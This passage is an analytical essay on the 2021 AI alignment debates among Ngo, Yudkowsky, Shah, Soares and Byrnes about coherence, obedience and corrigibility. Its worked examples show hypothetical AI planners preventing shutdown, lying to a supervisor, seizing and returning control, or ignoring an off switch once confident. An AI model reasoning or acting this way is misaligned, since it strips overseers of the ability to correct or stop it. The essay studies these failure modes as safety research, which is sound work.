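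### A comparison with recursive self-improvement

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their second log, on 14 September, with Ngo's earlier complaint that Yudkowsky leaned too heavily on consequentialism, as he had once leaned on recursive self-improvement. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused on self-improvement as a powerful abstraction and neglected what happens when such an abstraction is applied to a messy world. AI had since made great progress without improving itself.

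Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something, but not that the abstraction was at fault. He compared his mistake to worrying about how a company's app will handle a million users when the company will fail earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The worry may be sound, but something more mundane happens first. In AI, the mundane thing was that developers could get results by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky still expected a sufficiently smart AI that escaped control to improve itself rapidly. He said he had never claimed that AI needed self-improvement to reach human level.

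Ngo answered that an argument of this kind depends on a hidden premise that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction much less relevant. With that premise included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky accepted this and said people should learn to state such premises. Ngo then argued that knowing a surprising revolution in AI is coming makes the premise harder to believe, even if we don't know what the revolution will be. He said that if somebody had told them in 2008 that one was coming, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to AI risk.

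Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for surprises, and asked why Ngo expected one in this place. By "miracle", Yudkowsky meant a helpful development that his model did not predict, but Ngo had taken it to mean an event with almost no chance of happening. When Ngo asked for a probability, Yudkowsky put the chance of a miracle saving us below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to make use of one.

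Ngo's comparison is a good reason to be less confident, though it does not favour any particular alternative. The surprise about self-improvement was that AI could reach high ability by another route. The equivalent surprise about coherence would be a way to do very hard tasks with plans that do not lase. Ngo hoped that less general systems would provide one, but the earlier surprise is not evidence that they will.

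### A request for predictions

Later that day, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, and whether its successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky said the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, since natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savannah and they had also gone to the moon.

Ngo wanted predictions made before the facts were known. Yudkowsky said these were rare, because simpler observations had already covered what the theory predicts. For example, people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and prefer actions that probably lead to what they want most. If a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, they look for a way around it. Yudkowsky compared this to the evolutionary theory of psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody already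 knew that, but it is still evidence for the evolutionary theory, since if the theory were false, creatures could have evolved to love rolling down hills instead.

He did offer one advance prediction about AI. If developers trained a large neural network until it solved many new kinds of problem, he expected that by default it would give weights to features of outcomes and to possible paths through time, and would divide its limited resources between competing plans by roughly multiplying those weights. Ngo replied that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded.

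Ngo worried that clever people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Scientists guard against this by making predictions that could turn out false, and he was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed untroubled by the lack of them. Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said people could reason carefully from those two, or claim to be too humble to do so and then rely on some unstated theory anyway. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should be less confident than someone with a map but still has to guess which way is north and walk. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so flaws in the theory that led Yudkowsky to think they were lost mattered. Later, when Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's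 essay on how fast AI would develop, Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions its theories had made.

The examples from everyday life are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggested. A person following rules of thumb that usually serve their interests would also look for a way round the regulation, so that behaviour does not favour expected utility over looser accounts of planning. Apollo is stronger evidence that selection for one set of tasks can produce a planner that succeeds at very different ones. But it is a single case, and natural selection also produced millions of species that have done nothing similar.

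### Gravity, probability and Soros

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument in public after the second log appeared, and Shah and Yudkowsky's log reproduces part of it. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea alike. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world that led astronomers to Neptune, while probability theory is a tool for reasoning, so it is odd to expect a similar discovery from it. During the September debate, Ngo had named the central limit theorem, a result about the averages of many random quantities, as a source of novel predictions from probability. Yudkowsky had answered that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a novel prediction too.

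He now said that Ngo should be asking how we know a real system comes close to the abstraction. Similarly, people would have asked Newton why these particular calculations fitted the planets' motion, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful enough to deserve being applied to planets.

Ngo replied that he first wanted to know whether the abstraction in Yudkowsky's head, which Ngo did not share, made sense at all. When Yudkowsky told him that consequentialism predicted something, he reacted much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. Such a theory may be too vague to predict anything reliably, and Ngo wanted evidence that consequentialism was a more precise concept. He would have preferred a full explanation, but Yudkowsky had found that hard to give, so Ngo had asked for impressive predictions instead.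 He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps to separate real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

This is a better objection than the one he made in September. Expected utility is exact once somebody has specified the outcomes, probabilities and utilities. It is much less clear what these are for a cat, a company or a neural network, and the theorems do not help identify them.

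### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah had shown in 2018 that any agent maximises some utility function if an outcome can be a whole history of events. The function gives 1 point whenever the agent does what it would in fact do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for anything else. The agent then gets the highest possible score by acting as it already does, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Under this function, the fruit trader gains a point with every trade in the loop and loses nothing it values.

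So the fact that a system maximises some utility function does not show that it is pursuing a goal. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah did not expect anyone to build an advanced AI that only twitches. He thought people might well build goal-directed AI, but that the reasons to expect this are facts about people and training rather than theorems.

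Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, described such a connection. A consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. An agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to reform them, because doing so would get it more of what it wants.

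Training creates a similar pressure, even if the agent never examines its preferences. Suppose developers reward the fruit trader for the number of apples it has at the end of each day. A trader that goes round the loop ten times ends the day with ten fewer apples than one that refuses, so training weakens the habit. Some other utility function would give the loop the highest score, but this doesn't affect training because the developers aren't using that function. If they rewarded the number of trades instead, training would strengthen the habit. The pressure towards goals about outcomes therefore comes from a reward that depends on outcomes, which is the kind of extra fact Shah said the argument needed.

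The pressure also applies only to mistakes that training can find and that leave the agent worse off. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in earlier writing, where he claimed that strong optimisation should remove any incoherence simple enough for people to predict, so we should not expect to find a particular flaw in advance. That is a weaker claim than saying a powerful AI will be perfectly coherent.

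Ngo commented under Grace's post six months before his debate with Yudkowsky. Shah had shown that the simplest definition of a utility maximiser covers every agent, so Ngo thought somebody had to explain what it would mean for a real agent to be one before making a stronger argument that AI would become coherent. He was still waiting for this explanation in November.

### An egg and a wedding album

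In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised another objection to the argument. He argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing something worse by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve such losses. Other results do, but they either concern only beliefs or assume that preferences are complete. No utility function can represent incomplete preferences.

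Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Somebody may have no preference between them, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, by contrast, will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. The person choosing between the egg and the album therefore has a gap in their preferences and is not indifferent. Completeness forbids such gaps.

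A person with a gap in their preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. They start with the egg and a dollar, swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they have lost the dollar. Thornley's answer is that the person can follow a rule of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they turned down the egg with the dollar, they now refuse the egg without it. They keep the album and avoid the loss, even though the gap in their preferences remains.

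One reader commented under *There are no coherence theorems* that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky's own, looser definition covers any result showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour can be described as coherent in a certain way. By that definition, coherence theorems plainly exist. But the looser definition does not support the conclusion Thornley was attacking, because an agent can be coherent in some way without maximising expected utility.

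Others objected that Thornley assumes an agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and real agents don't know this. He needs the assumption to prove that his rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, whatever series of choices it faces. But in ordinary trading, where an agent can always keep what it has, it only needs to remember what it turned down. For example, the person with the album can refuse the bare egg without having foreseen the offer.

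Another commenter defended completeness as a reasonable condition and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system without it. The challenge is fair, because a rule that works for an egg and an album might be a burden in a long project with thousands of choices. The rule also makes an agent look more decisive over time. Once the person has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, they behave as if they preferred the album to the egg alone. Still, without a utility function, they have stopped acting against their own preferences, which is all that Yudkowsky's first description of coherence required.

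### The same skill with different aims

Soares wrote that the theorems "say nothing about which direction" a plan must point. Training narrows the possibilities, but it may leave several. Suppose the fruit trader learns from its daily reward to refuse every losing trade. It may want apples, or red fruit if all the apples in training were red, or a high figure in the ledger where somebody records the apples. A trader with any of these aims would refuse to trade five apples for two oranges and then those oranges for four apples. Traders with different aims would behave differently only when somebody offered green apples or left the ledger where the trader could change it.

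## An AI whose goal is to obey

The fruit trader's possible aims (apples, red fruit or a high figure in the ledger) are all about how things stand at the end of the day's trading. A goal can also be about how a system behaves along the way. Ngo raised this on 5 September, the first day of the debate, claiming in his first log with Yudkowsky that "something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate". Deontology is the ethical view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, and Ngo had in mind an agent that cares about its own conduct. Yudkowsky replied that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient than they are.

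### Obedience and paperclips

Ngo decided that he had phrased the claim badly and turned to an example from an earlier email discussion. A mind whose rough goal was obedience seemed just as plausible to him as one whose rough goal was paperclips. If developers trained an agent on a large amount of data that roughly rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to become, by default, a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People do many things that go against that instinct, so he was not claiming that the agent would always obey, but he called such a constraint a good starting point.

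Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant a drive to obey as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Humans have no such instinct, although natural selection rewarded only genetic fitness. Ngo answered that human ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that selection had not given them the goal of maximising it. His answer is stronger for an AI that learns from human writing, because it will probably have a concept of obedience before anyone rewards it for obeying.

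Yudkowsky replied that strong optimisation for one thing still tends to produce something else that goes along with it during training, though he admitted that gradient descent works differently from evolution. For example, an AI that developers reward for obeying might learn to do whatever earns a high rating. Ngo had heard this possibility discussed most, and asked whether Yudkowsky was worried about it in particular or about such substitutes in general. Yudkowsky did not say, but further claimed that there were "basic structural reasons" why paperclips would be much easier to train than obedience, even if developers could somehow give an AI exactly the simple desire they were rewarding.

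### A rule for every situation

When Ngo asked for the structural reasons, Yudkowsky asked in return why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Ngo clarified that he agreed nobody can simply replace consequentialism with deontology. He wanted to know why, among the high-level concepts a mind might aim at, goals about outcomes should be more natural than goals about conduct.

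Yudkowsky explained that because the world is complicated, even a simple outcome may require very complicated actions. People who do not trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly about a goal do the reasoning themselves and hand over a book of rules. But the book would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to work as well as a general intelligence that looks at the world and picks its own actions.

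Suppose a courier makes 20 yes-or-no observations on each trip, such as whether the bridge is open, whether it is raining and whether anyone is at home. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A book with one rule for each, at 50 rules to a page, would have about 21,000 pages, and every further observation would double its length. A courier who can plan needs only a one-line instruction to get the parcel to its owner, dry and before noon, and will work out what to do in each situation.

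That is only the worst case, because one rule can cover many situations. "If the bridge is closed, take the tunnel" covers half of them. But short rules fail when the observations interact, such as when the tunnel is flooded on the day the bridge is closed, and whoever writes the book has to foresee each exception.

Ngo agreed with all of this and apologised for making his original claim far too general. This is a good argument against using rules instead of planning, but his obedient AI would still plan. Given a parcel, it would search for a way to deliver it that counts as doing what the dispatcher asked. "Do what the dispatcher asked" can also be stated in one line. This courier has a goal in the search sense just as much as one who cares only about delivered parcels, but the content of the goal differs. The argument about the book of regulations therefore gives no reason to expect an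 AI that pursues paperclips rather than obedience.

Obedience may also be a less natural goal than making paperclips because anyone can count paperclips, while whether an act is obedient depends on what the person who gave the order meant, including in cases they never considered. Yudkowsky did not make this argument in the exchange. He suggested resuming with why obedience is unnatural compared with paperclips, but on 8 September Ngo thought another starting point would be more useful. Later that day, Ngo asked what makes it hard to train a search process with blind spots or "deontological overrides". Yudkowsky replied with a comparison between a superintelligence and a time machine, but said this was probably not quite what Ngo was asking. Ngo then rephrased his question without the overrides. Yudkowsky came closest to returning to obedience when he argued that strong planners resist shutdown.

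Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the debate, commented on 6 September that deontology has more to do with coordination than with optimisation, because agents that follow rules are easier to reason about and so easier to trust. He thought people were right to prefer this in other optimisers, human or not, and to accept "the resulting competence tax". Ngo agreed that trust was a good reason to want such agents. However, training does not automatically produce agents that people would find trustworthy. How much competence people can give up also depends on the task. Someone choosing among many couriers can insist on a predictable one, but Yudkowsky was discussing a pivotal act that he thought only a very capable system could perform.

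### Honour and the instinct not to kill

On 14 September, Ngo asked what a person's utility function assigns numbers to. Yudkowsky replied, in their second log, that someone would have to do exercises to share his concept of utility, such as taking a few dozen choices that supposedly violate expected utility and working out how to extract money from whoever makes them. Ngo then imagined an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down money.

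Yudkowsky argued that either "you" can see honour as helping to navigate towards some destination, or selection for other final outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo objected that people often don't see their own concepts this way. Someone with an instinct not to kill doesn't usually think of it as a means to anything, even though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky answered that such people still have a consequentialist structure but don't fully understand it.

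Ngo pointed out that evolution had shaped this structure for a different environment. He thought people could be consequentialists in a new environment only if they reflected on the structure or if the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky said this was false, because a simple pattern can carry over between environments that are only weakly similar. He said the coherence in the brain is simple, even though the brain is large. Ngo asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of these simple patterns. Yudkowsky said no, and doubted that it was even universal. He recalled that among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, fights within the tribe cause 40% of men's deaths.

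Even if he remembered the figure correctly, it does not show that the Yanomami lack the instinct. People can have an instinct and still act against it out of anger or a desire for revenge, just as people with a survival instinct sometimes risk their lives.

Ngo then realised that he had taken "you" to mean the honourable agent, while Yudkowsky meant an observer. Yudkowsky said it would not have occurred to him to expect so much self-knowledge from anything short of a superintelligence. He said he had time to work out why a thought did anything for at most 0.01% of his own thoughts.

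Yudkowsky and Ngo were also asking different questions about honour. Yudkowsky's two possibilities are about where honour comes from, while Ngo was asking what an honourable person is trying to do. Suppose that merchants who cheat lose their customers, so that over many generations honest families prosper and teach their children to be honest. The money that honesty brings in can explain why these merchants are honest. But one of them may well refuse £100 to cheat a stranger who will never find out, because he now cares about being honest.

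The merchant example is encouraging for anyone who wants to train obedience, because it shows that selection for outcomes can produce a goal about conduct, and that the goal can last when the conduct is no longer profitable. It also illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about training, because the process rewarded keeping customers but the merchant came to care about something else.

### "The humans will remain in control"

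In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (December 2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses a course of action by how the world will be after that course of action is finished, and usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens in the meantime. For example, a customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another seems to be wasting money, unless he enjoys watching the employee run around frantically.

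Byrnes thought that our ability to turn off an AI when we want to is not a fact about the distant future. He was inclined to say that preferences purely over future states are incompatible with corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. People care about things besides future states, so he thought it would be foolish to build AIs that don't.

His example was an AI that wants humans to remain in control. This differs from wanting humans to end up in control, which would allow the AI to take power, use it for a while and hand it back. He proposed an AI that scores each plan it considers on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the two scores and picks a plan that does well.

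Suppose a project lasts ten years and the AI has three plans.

| Plan | Paperclips, as % of the maximum | Share of the time humans are in control | Humans in control at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work under human direction | 60 | 100% | Yes |
| Take control and return it after eight years | 90 | 20% | Yes |
| Take control and keep it | 100 | 0% | No |

Suppose the AI gives a plan 100 points if humans are in control at the end and 0 if they are not, then averages this with the plan's paperclip score. The three plans score 80, 95 and 50, so the AI chooses the second, taking control and later returning it. If it instead gives points for the share of time that humans are in control, the plans score 80, 55 and 50, so it chooses the first and works under human direction.

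The result depends on how the AI combines the scores. If human control counts for 20% of the total, the plans score 68, 76 and 80, and the AI takes control permanently. One reader said he would much rather have three stars for paperclips and five for human control than the reverse, although the average is the same. Byrnes agreed that a simple average might not be enough and suggested adding a minimum score for control. With a minimum of 95, only the first plan in the table would be acceptable, whatever the weights.

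Byrnes thought nobody knew how to write "the humans will remain in control" as a formula. He expected an AI to learn such concepts the way people do. "Going to the football game" is a bundle of present actions, later actions and expectations, and people can easily tell whether a plan fits it. Developers would have to use labelled examples to connect the AI's concept of human control to its choices, and they would have to detect situations too unlike those examples. Byrnes admitted that this would be hard to get exactly right. He was offering a direction for research and a reply to the claim that any such attempt must fail.

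### Objections to the distinction

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes at first contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over trajectories (whole histories of the world). One commenter said that this distinction was "getting at something" but was broken. He argued that preferences over trajectories are still preferences over consequences in the physical world, and are if anything the purest form of consequentialism. He added that Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had found that they would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states.

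A small example shows how this could happen. An agent chooses whether to switch itself off. If it stays on, it spends each of the next three days in one of two rooms. It can therefore end up off, in the first room or in the second. If somebody picks its favourite final state at random, it has a reason to stay on two times out of three. But there are 2³ = 8 possible histories of the three days if it stays on and only one if it switches off, so if somebody picks its favourite history at random, it has a reason to stay on eight times out of nine.

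This is true of most preferences over histories, but Byrnes was not proposing to pick one at random. He replied that a preference for not turning left right now is also a preference over histories, and it does not depend on the distant future. The commenter agreed that the argument that agents will seek power does not work for agents that care only about the short term. Byrnes decided to drop the word "trajectories" and speak of preferences about anything other than future states.

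The same commenter also objected that whether people can turn off an AI depends on what would happen if they tried, which no record of what did happen can settle. An AI that only wanted shutdown to happen exactly when the switch was pressed might manipulate people into pressing it or leaving it alone. Byrnes answered that a score for whole histories could also be lower for those in which the AI manipulates people.

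The reader who wanted five stars for human control doubted that the proposal made the problem any easier. He thought anyone who could safely specify "humans remain in control" would already have solved alignment, and that there might be much better futures in which humans are not in control. Byrnes answered that if people knew exactly which long-term future they wanted, and how to build an AI that wanted it too, they should build that AI instead. But they currently know neither, he argued, so an AI that leaves people in control would be useful. The reader largely agreed but still thought the proposal solved little. He wrote that an AI with this preference might seize power to force people to stay in charge, and asked why developers who could point an AI at an abstract concept shouldn't point it at what humanity really wants.

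### The dispute over Yudkowsky's meaning

Byrnes returned to the subject in a 2025 post. He wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect, at least as a strong default, that superintelligent AI would be purely consequentialist, meaning that it would care only about future states. Several commenters said he had misread Yudkowsky.

One of them said that Yudkowsky had never claimed that all of a superintelligence's preferences would be about future outcomes. He added that nobody he knew thought rational people must care only about the distant future, since people sometimes pay to visit a theme park. He would also count a preference for the world to continuously keep some property as consequentialist, because the consequences still determine what the agent does.

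To defend his reading, Byrnes cited Yudkowsky's earlier writing on coherence. As Shah had pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can rank whole histories. Yet Yudkowsky wrote as though an observer could see an agent defeating its own aims. Byrnes concluded that Yudkowsky was either tacitly assuming that preferences are about future states or making errors throughout.

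The commenter replied that Yudkowsky usually stated what the agent in each example wanted. In one, a hospital administrator cares only about the total number of lives saved. Yudkowsky had also written that valuing the feelings one has while deciding is not mathematically improper, though he thought those feelings were a poor reason for a choice when lives are at stake. This is good evidence that he did not think preferences must be about the future. The reply also weakens Byrnes's dilemma, because someone who knows what an agent wants can tell when the agent is defeating itself.

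Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky expected smart AIs to have utility functions over whole histories of the universe, and that by "consequentialism" he meant only the general need to search for solutions to new problems. The commenter suggested that Byrnes find another word for caring only about the far future. Byrnes added a caveat to his post but was not convinced. He strongly suspected that Yudkowsky would answer any question about utility functions correctly if asked directly. He also guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky had not fully worked Shah's point into the rest of his thinking.

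### Two readings of the 2021 text

| | Future-only reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| What a consequentialist ranks | How the world will be after it has acted | Anything its actions affect, including what happens on the way |
| "The humans will remain in control" | Not a consequentialist goal | A consequentialist goal |

The future-only reading fits most of the examples and metaphors in the 2021 logs. Yudkowsky's time machine produces outputs that lead to more paperclips later. He also spoke of plans that "end up with outcomes" that score highly, and of paths through time to particular destinations. Soares used "consequentialist" in a similar way in his notes of 12 September. He wrote that Yudkowsky did not think it impossible to build an AI with a "non-consequentialist" or "deferential" property, only that such properties do not appear by default. This suggests that Soares, at least,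 thought of deference as something other than consequentialism.

The definitions fit the broad reading better. A "result-scoring function" can score any kind of result, including a record of everything that happened. Yudkowsky described expected utility as attaching weights to paths through time, not only to where they end. He also asked whether selection for "other final outcomes" would have produced honour. The word "other" suggests that honour could be a final outcome too, though one word typed in a chat is weak evidence.

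Older work from MIRI also supports the broad reading. A commenter had told Byrnes that MIRI's paper on corrigibility assigned utilities to complete histories of a three-step scenario. Byrnes thanked the commenter for the correction but still took the 2021 conversations as strong evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AI to care purely about the long term.

On balance, the broad reading better captures what Yudkowsky meant by "goal", but Byrnes was right that the conversations hardly cover an AI that cares about anything besides later states. The commenters were defending a definition, while Byrnes was describing the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares usually had in mind. Ngo's question about what utility functions assign numbers to might have made this difference clear in 2021, but he was advised to do exercises instead of being given an answer.

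### What each reading means for safety

If consequentialists care only about future states, an AI that wants humans to remain in control is not purely a consequentialist, so the argument that consequentialists are dangerous does not fully apply to it. Anyone who still expects danger has to explain why training would produce an AI that cares only about future states, or why an AI with mixed preferences would not keep them.

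One commenter in 2025 gave a reason of the second kind. He argued that an AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want this too, but an AI with a rule against committing murder itself has no such reason to pass the rule on, because its successor's acts are not its own. He compared such a rule to disgust at insects, since someone who hates picking them up may happily hire another person to do it.

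A second commenter found disgust a poor comparison. He argued that someone who really values integrity, if asked to build a successor with integrity, would either try or admit that they would not. He also thought it bizarre to endorse a rule for oneself but not for one's successors, since one's future self is a kind of successor. Byrnes replied that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously does not refer to the AI itself, so the AI would have reason to pass it on. The first commenter accepted this. His argument then still applies to rules that mention only the agent's own acts, but not to "The humans will remain in control."

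On the broad reading, an obedient AI is a consequentialist, but whether it is dangerous depends on the content of its goal. In the earlier example, where a supervisor might switch the paperclip machine off at noon, the plan to repair the machine and disable the switch scored 135, and the plan to run it as it was scored 75. Suppose the program now loses 100 points for disabling the switch. The first plan then scores only 35, so the program runs the machine as it is, although its search is as strong as before.

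But suppose the program can also tell the supervisor, falsely, that the noon shutdown is off. The supervisor goes home, and the program repairs the machine and makes 140 clips. This plan scores highest because the program loses points only for tampering with the switch. A rule against lying would block this plan but might leave other loopholes. A broad concept such as human control would presumably rule out both plans, provided the program's concept matches ours in cases its training didn't include.

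The commenters in 2025 disagreed about how far to rely on this. The commenter who brought up disgust said that an agent with several goals looks for plans that satisfy all of them, and that it would see what a human calls a loophole as a clever solution. The commenter who defended integrity replied that a person who really has integrity does not look for loopholes.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, has since proposed removing the competing goals. According to a podcast summary by Wilbin, Harms would train an AI to defer to human control as its only objective, without moral values or a separate goal of avoiding harm. Developers would reward it for being willing to shut down or give up power, for example. Harms argues that earlier proposals made deference a constraint on some other goal, and that this goal gave the AI reasons to resist.

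This goes further than Ngo, who expected obedience to compete with an AI's other motives, and than Byrnes, who combined control with paperclips. It would remove the program's reason to deceive the supervisor, because the program would care about paperclips only when somebody asked for them. It would not answer Yudkowsky's first objection to Ngo, because an AI rewarded for deferring may still learn to care about something that only correlated with deference during training.

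## A plan that overcomes obstacles but accepts shutdown

In 2021 MIRI was mostly concerned with an AI that has to achieve something difficult in the world and still let people stop it. Unlike an AI trained only to defer, such an AI has a project of its own to protect. In his notes of 12 September, Soares used his image of a plan as a laser to explain why he thought it was so hard to get an AI that does both.

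### Fog, mirrors and people

Soares used the analogy of a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. Fog may scatter the beam and mirrors may send it elsewhere, so a plan that hits the target in most conditions must include ways to refocus and redirect it. The fog stands for people who shut the AI down, and the mirrors stand for people who change what it plans for. We want the plan to correct for real fog and mirrors but not for these people, and Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

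Suppose a planner's project is worth 10 if it runs to the end and 0 if people shut the planner down first. The chance of shutdown is 0.3, and preventing it would reduce the project's value by 1. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 if the planner does nothing, and 10 − 1 = 9 if it prevents shutdown. It therefore prevents shutdown, and would do so as long as the reduction was less than 3. If the 0.3 were the chance of a power cut, the planner would install a back-up generator for the same reason. Its calculation includes the chance of an interruption, but not who or what causes it.

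Developers might try to solve this by making shutdown worth something to the planner. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, and the planner can also cause a shutdown itself, which reduces its payoff by 1. The table shows the planner's expected payoff from each action as the project's prospects change.

| Value of finishing the project | Leave the switch alone | Prevent shutdown | Cause shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
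| 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 19 | 9 |

The planner leaves the switch alone only in the middle row. It causes a shutdown when its prospects are poor, perhaps by alarming its operators, and prevents one when they are very good. For it to leave the switch alone in every row, the value of shutdown would have to change along with its prospects. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes a proposal of this kind by Stuart Armstrong, which adds a correcting term that always keeps the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

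MIRI had examined Armstrong's idea in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. On 7 November 2021 Soares listed what had gone wrong with this and other attempts. Some gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down. Others made it willing to bet at absurd odds that it would stay on. A correcting term can have this effect because it makes up for any loss that comes with shutdown, so a bet that wins 1 if the AI stays on and loses 100 if people shut it down looks to the AI like a certain gain of 1. In other attempts the AI was not corrigible at all. For example, it might destructively scan somebody's brain against their will, then ignore their colleagues' protests because it could consult the scan instead.

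### A claim about defaults

Yudkowsky called Soares's image a good analogy for why corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary to" being a powerful planner, and not just a separate property that developers have to add. He also cited a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days describing systems that would let people shut them down without steering people into doing so, and others found a flaw in every one. Soares said MIRI had wanted to show that the conflict between corrigibility and strong planning was only superficial, and had failed. He compared it to the conflict between strong planning and the fruit trader's losing trades.

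These failures are evidence that the problem is hard, but outsiders cannot easily assess them. Soares recalled that the 2015 paper covered only one of many ideas. Yudkowsky said that people outside MIRI sometimes published solutions that MIRI had already dismissed because they would fail for powerful agents. He gave a mocking example of a system that cannot imagine new situations and is never trained on shutdown. Such a system does not learn to avoid shutdown, but this is not evidence about how a system that can work out for itself what a switch does would behave.

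Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thought a corrigible planner was impossible. Soares wrote that someone with enough mastery could design a mind whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, just as they could design one that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But ordinary training rewards true beliefs and effective plans, so it works against both designs. Yudkowsky had said in September that he could build a superintelligence with that false belief if he had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. When Ngo remarked on 7 November that Yudkowsky kept calling things very hard rather than impossible, Yudkowsky added that they were hard "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you".

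The laser analogy is convincing for a plan selected only for hitting its target, but its implications are less clear if accepting shutdown is part of the target. For example, a courier told to deliver a parcel unless the dispatcher cancels the order will find a way around a closed bridge, but will still turn back if the dispatcher cancels.

### Shah and an AI that learns what people want

Shah made this objection on 6 November. He said the September discussion, like MIRI's 2015 paper, seemed to assume a system that already had a goal, with corrigibility imposed "from the outside". He thought the goal itself could be corrigible, and gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed in 2016.

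In CIRL, a person and an AI work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with a probability for each reward the person might have in mind and a model of how people would behave if they wanted each one. It updates the probabilities as it watches what people do. Shah expected that, while it was unsure, such an AI would ask people useful questions and be careful about irreversible actions. It would do both because they raise its expected reward, so he thought CIRL showed that both are compatible with plans that lase.

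An AI of this kind can also have a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose it has a plan that is worth 10 to people with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the plan is bad, people always press the off switch. If it is good, they press it by mistake 5% of the time. When somebody presses the switch, the AI calculates that the probability that the plan is bad has risen from 0.4 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.93. It now expects continuing to do harm, so it stops.

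Now suppose the AI has watched people for years and is 99% sure the plan is good. When somebody presses the switch, the probability that the plan is bad rises only to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17. Continuing is worth about 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 20 = 5, which is better than stopping, so the AI ignores the switch if it can.

Shah accepted from the start that a CIRL agent would eventually stop deferring. He didn't see why this would matter, since by then it should have learned what people actually want. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the AI's model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and that nobody knows a model that would lead it to the right answer. For example, an AI that assumes people always choose what is best for them might watch gamblers and conclude that they value losing money, and more observation would only make it more certain. Yudkowsky said that if developers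 did have the right model, the AI would not need to be corrigible, because it could safely ignore them.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why the AI would be so cooperative early on. Yudkowsky said that he too would ask questions and act carefully if he woke up in an alien world, even though he is not corrigible. Shah answered that Yudkowsky would be trying not to get killed, while a CIRL agent would be trying to help. Yudkowsky said the agent would be trying to maximise whatever the true reward turns out to be, and Shah agreed that this was more accurate. A weak CIRL agent might grab the hand of somebody falling off a cliff because it can bring about only two outcomes and prefers the one where the person lives. Yudkowsky expected that once the agent had many more options, it would prefer futures that people would not value at all.

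Ngo objected that Shah's description would also fit AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, if "goodness" were replaced with "winningness". AlphaStar sends out scouts to learn more and plays safe while it is unsure how to win. Ngo argued that being unsure about one's goal is equivalent to having a fixed goal and being unsure about some fact about people. Shah agreed and said he had proved this equivalence himself. He was claiming only that a suitable CIRL agent could exist, not that anyone knew how to write one.

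### Two purposes for one word

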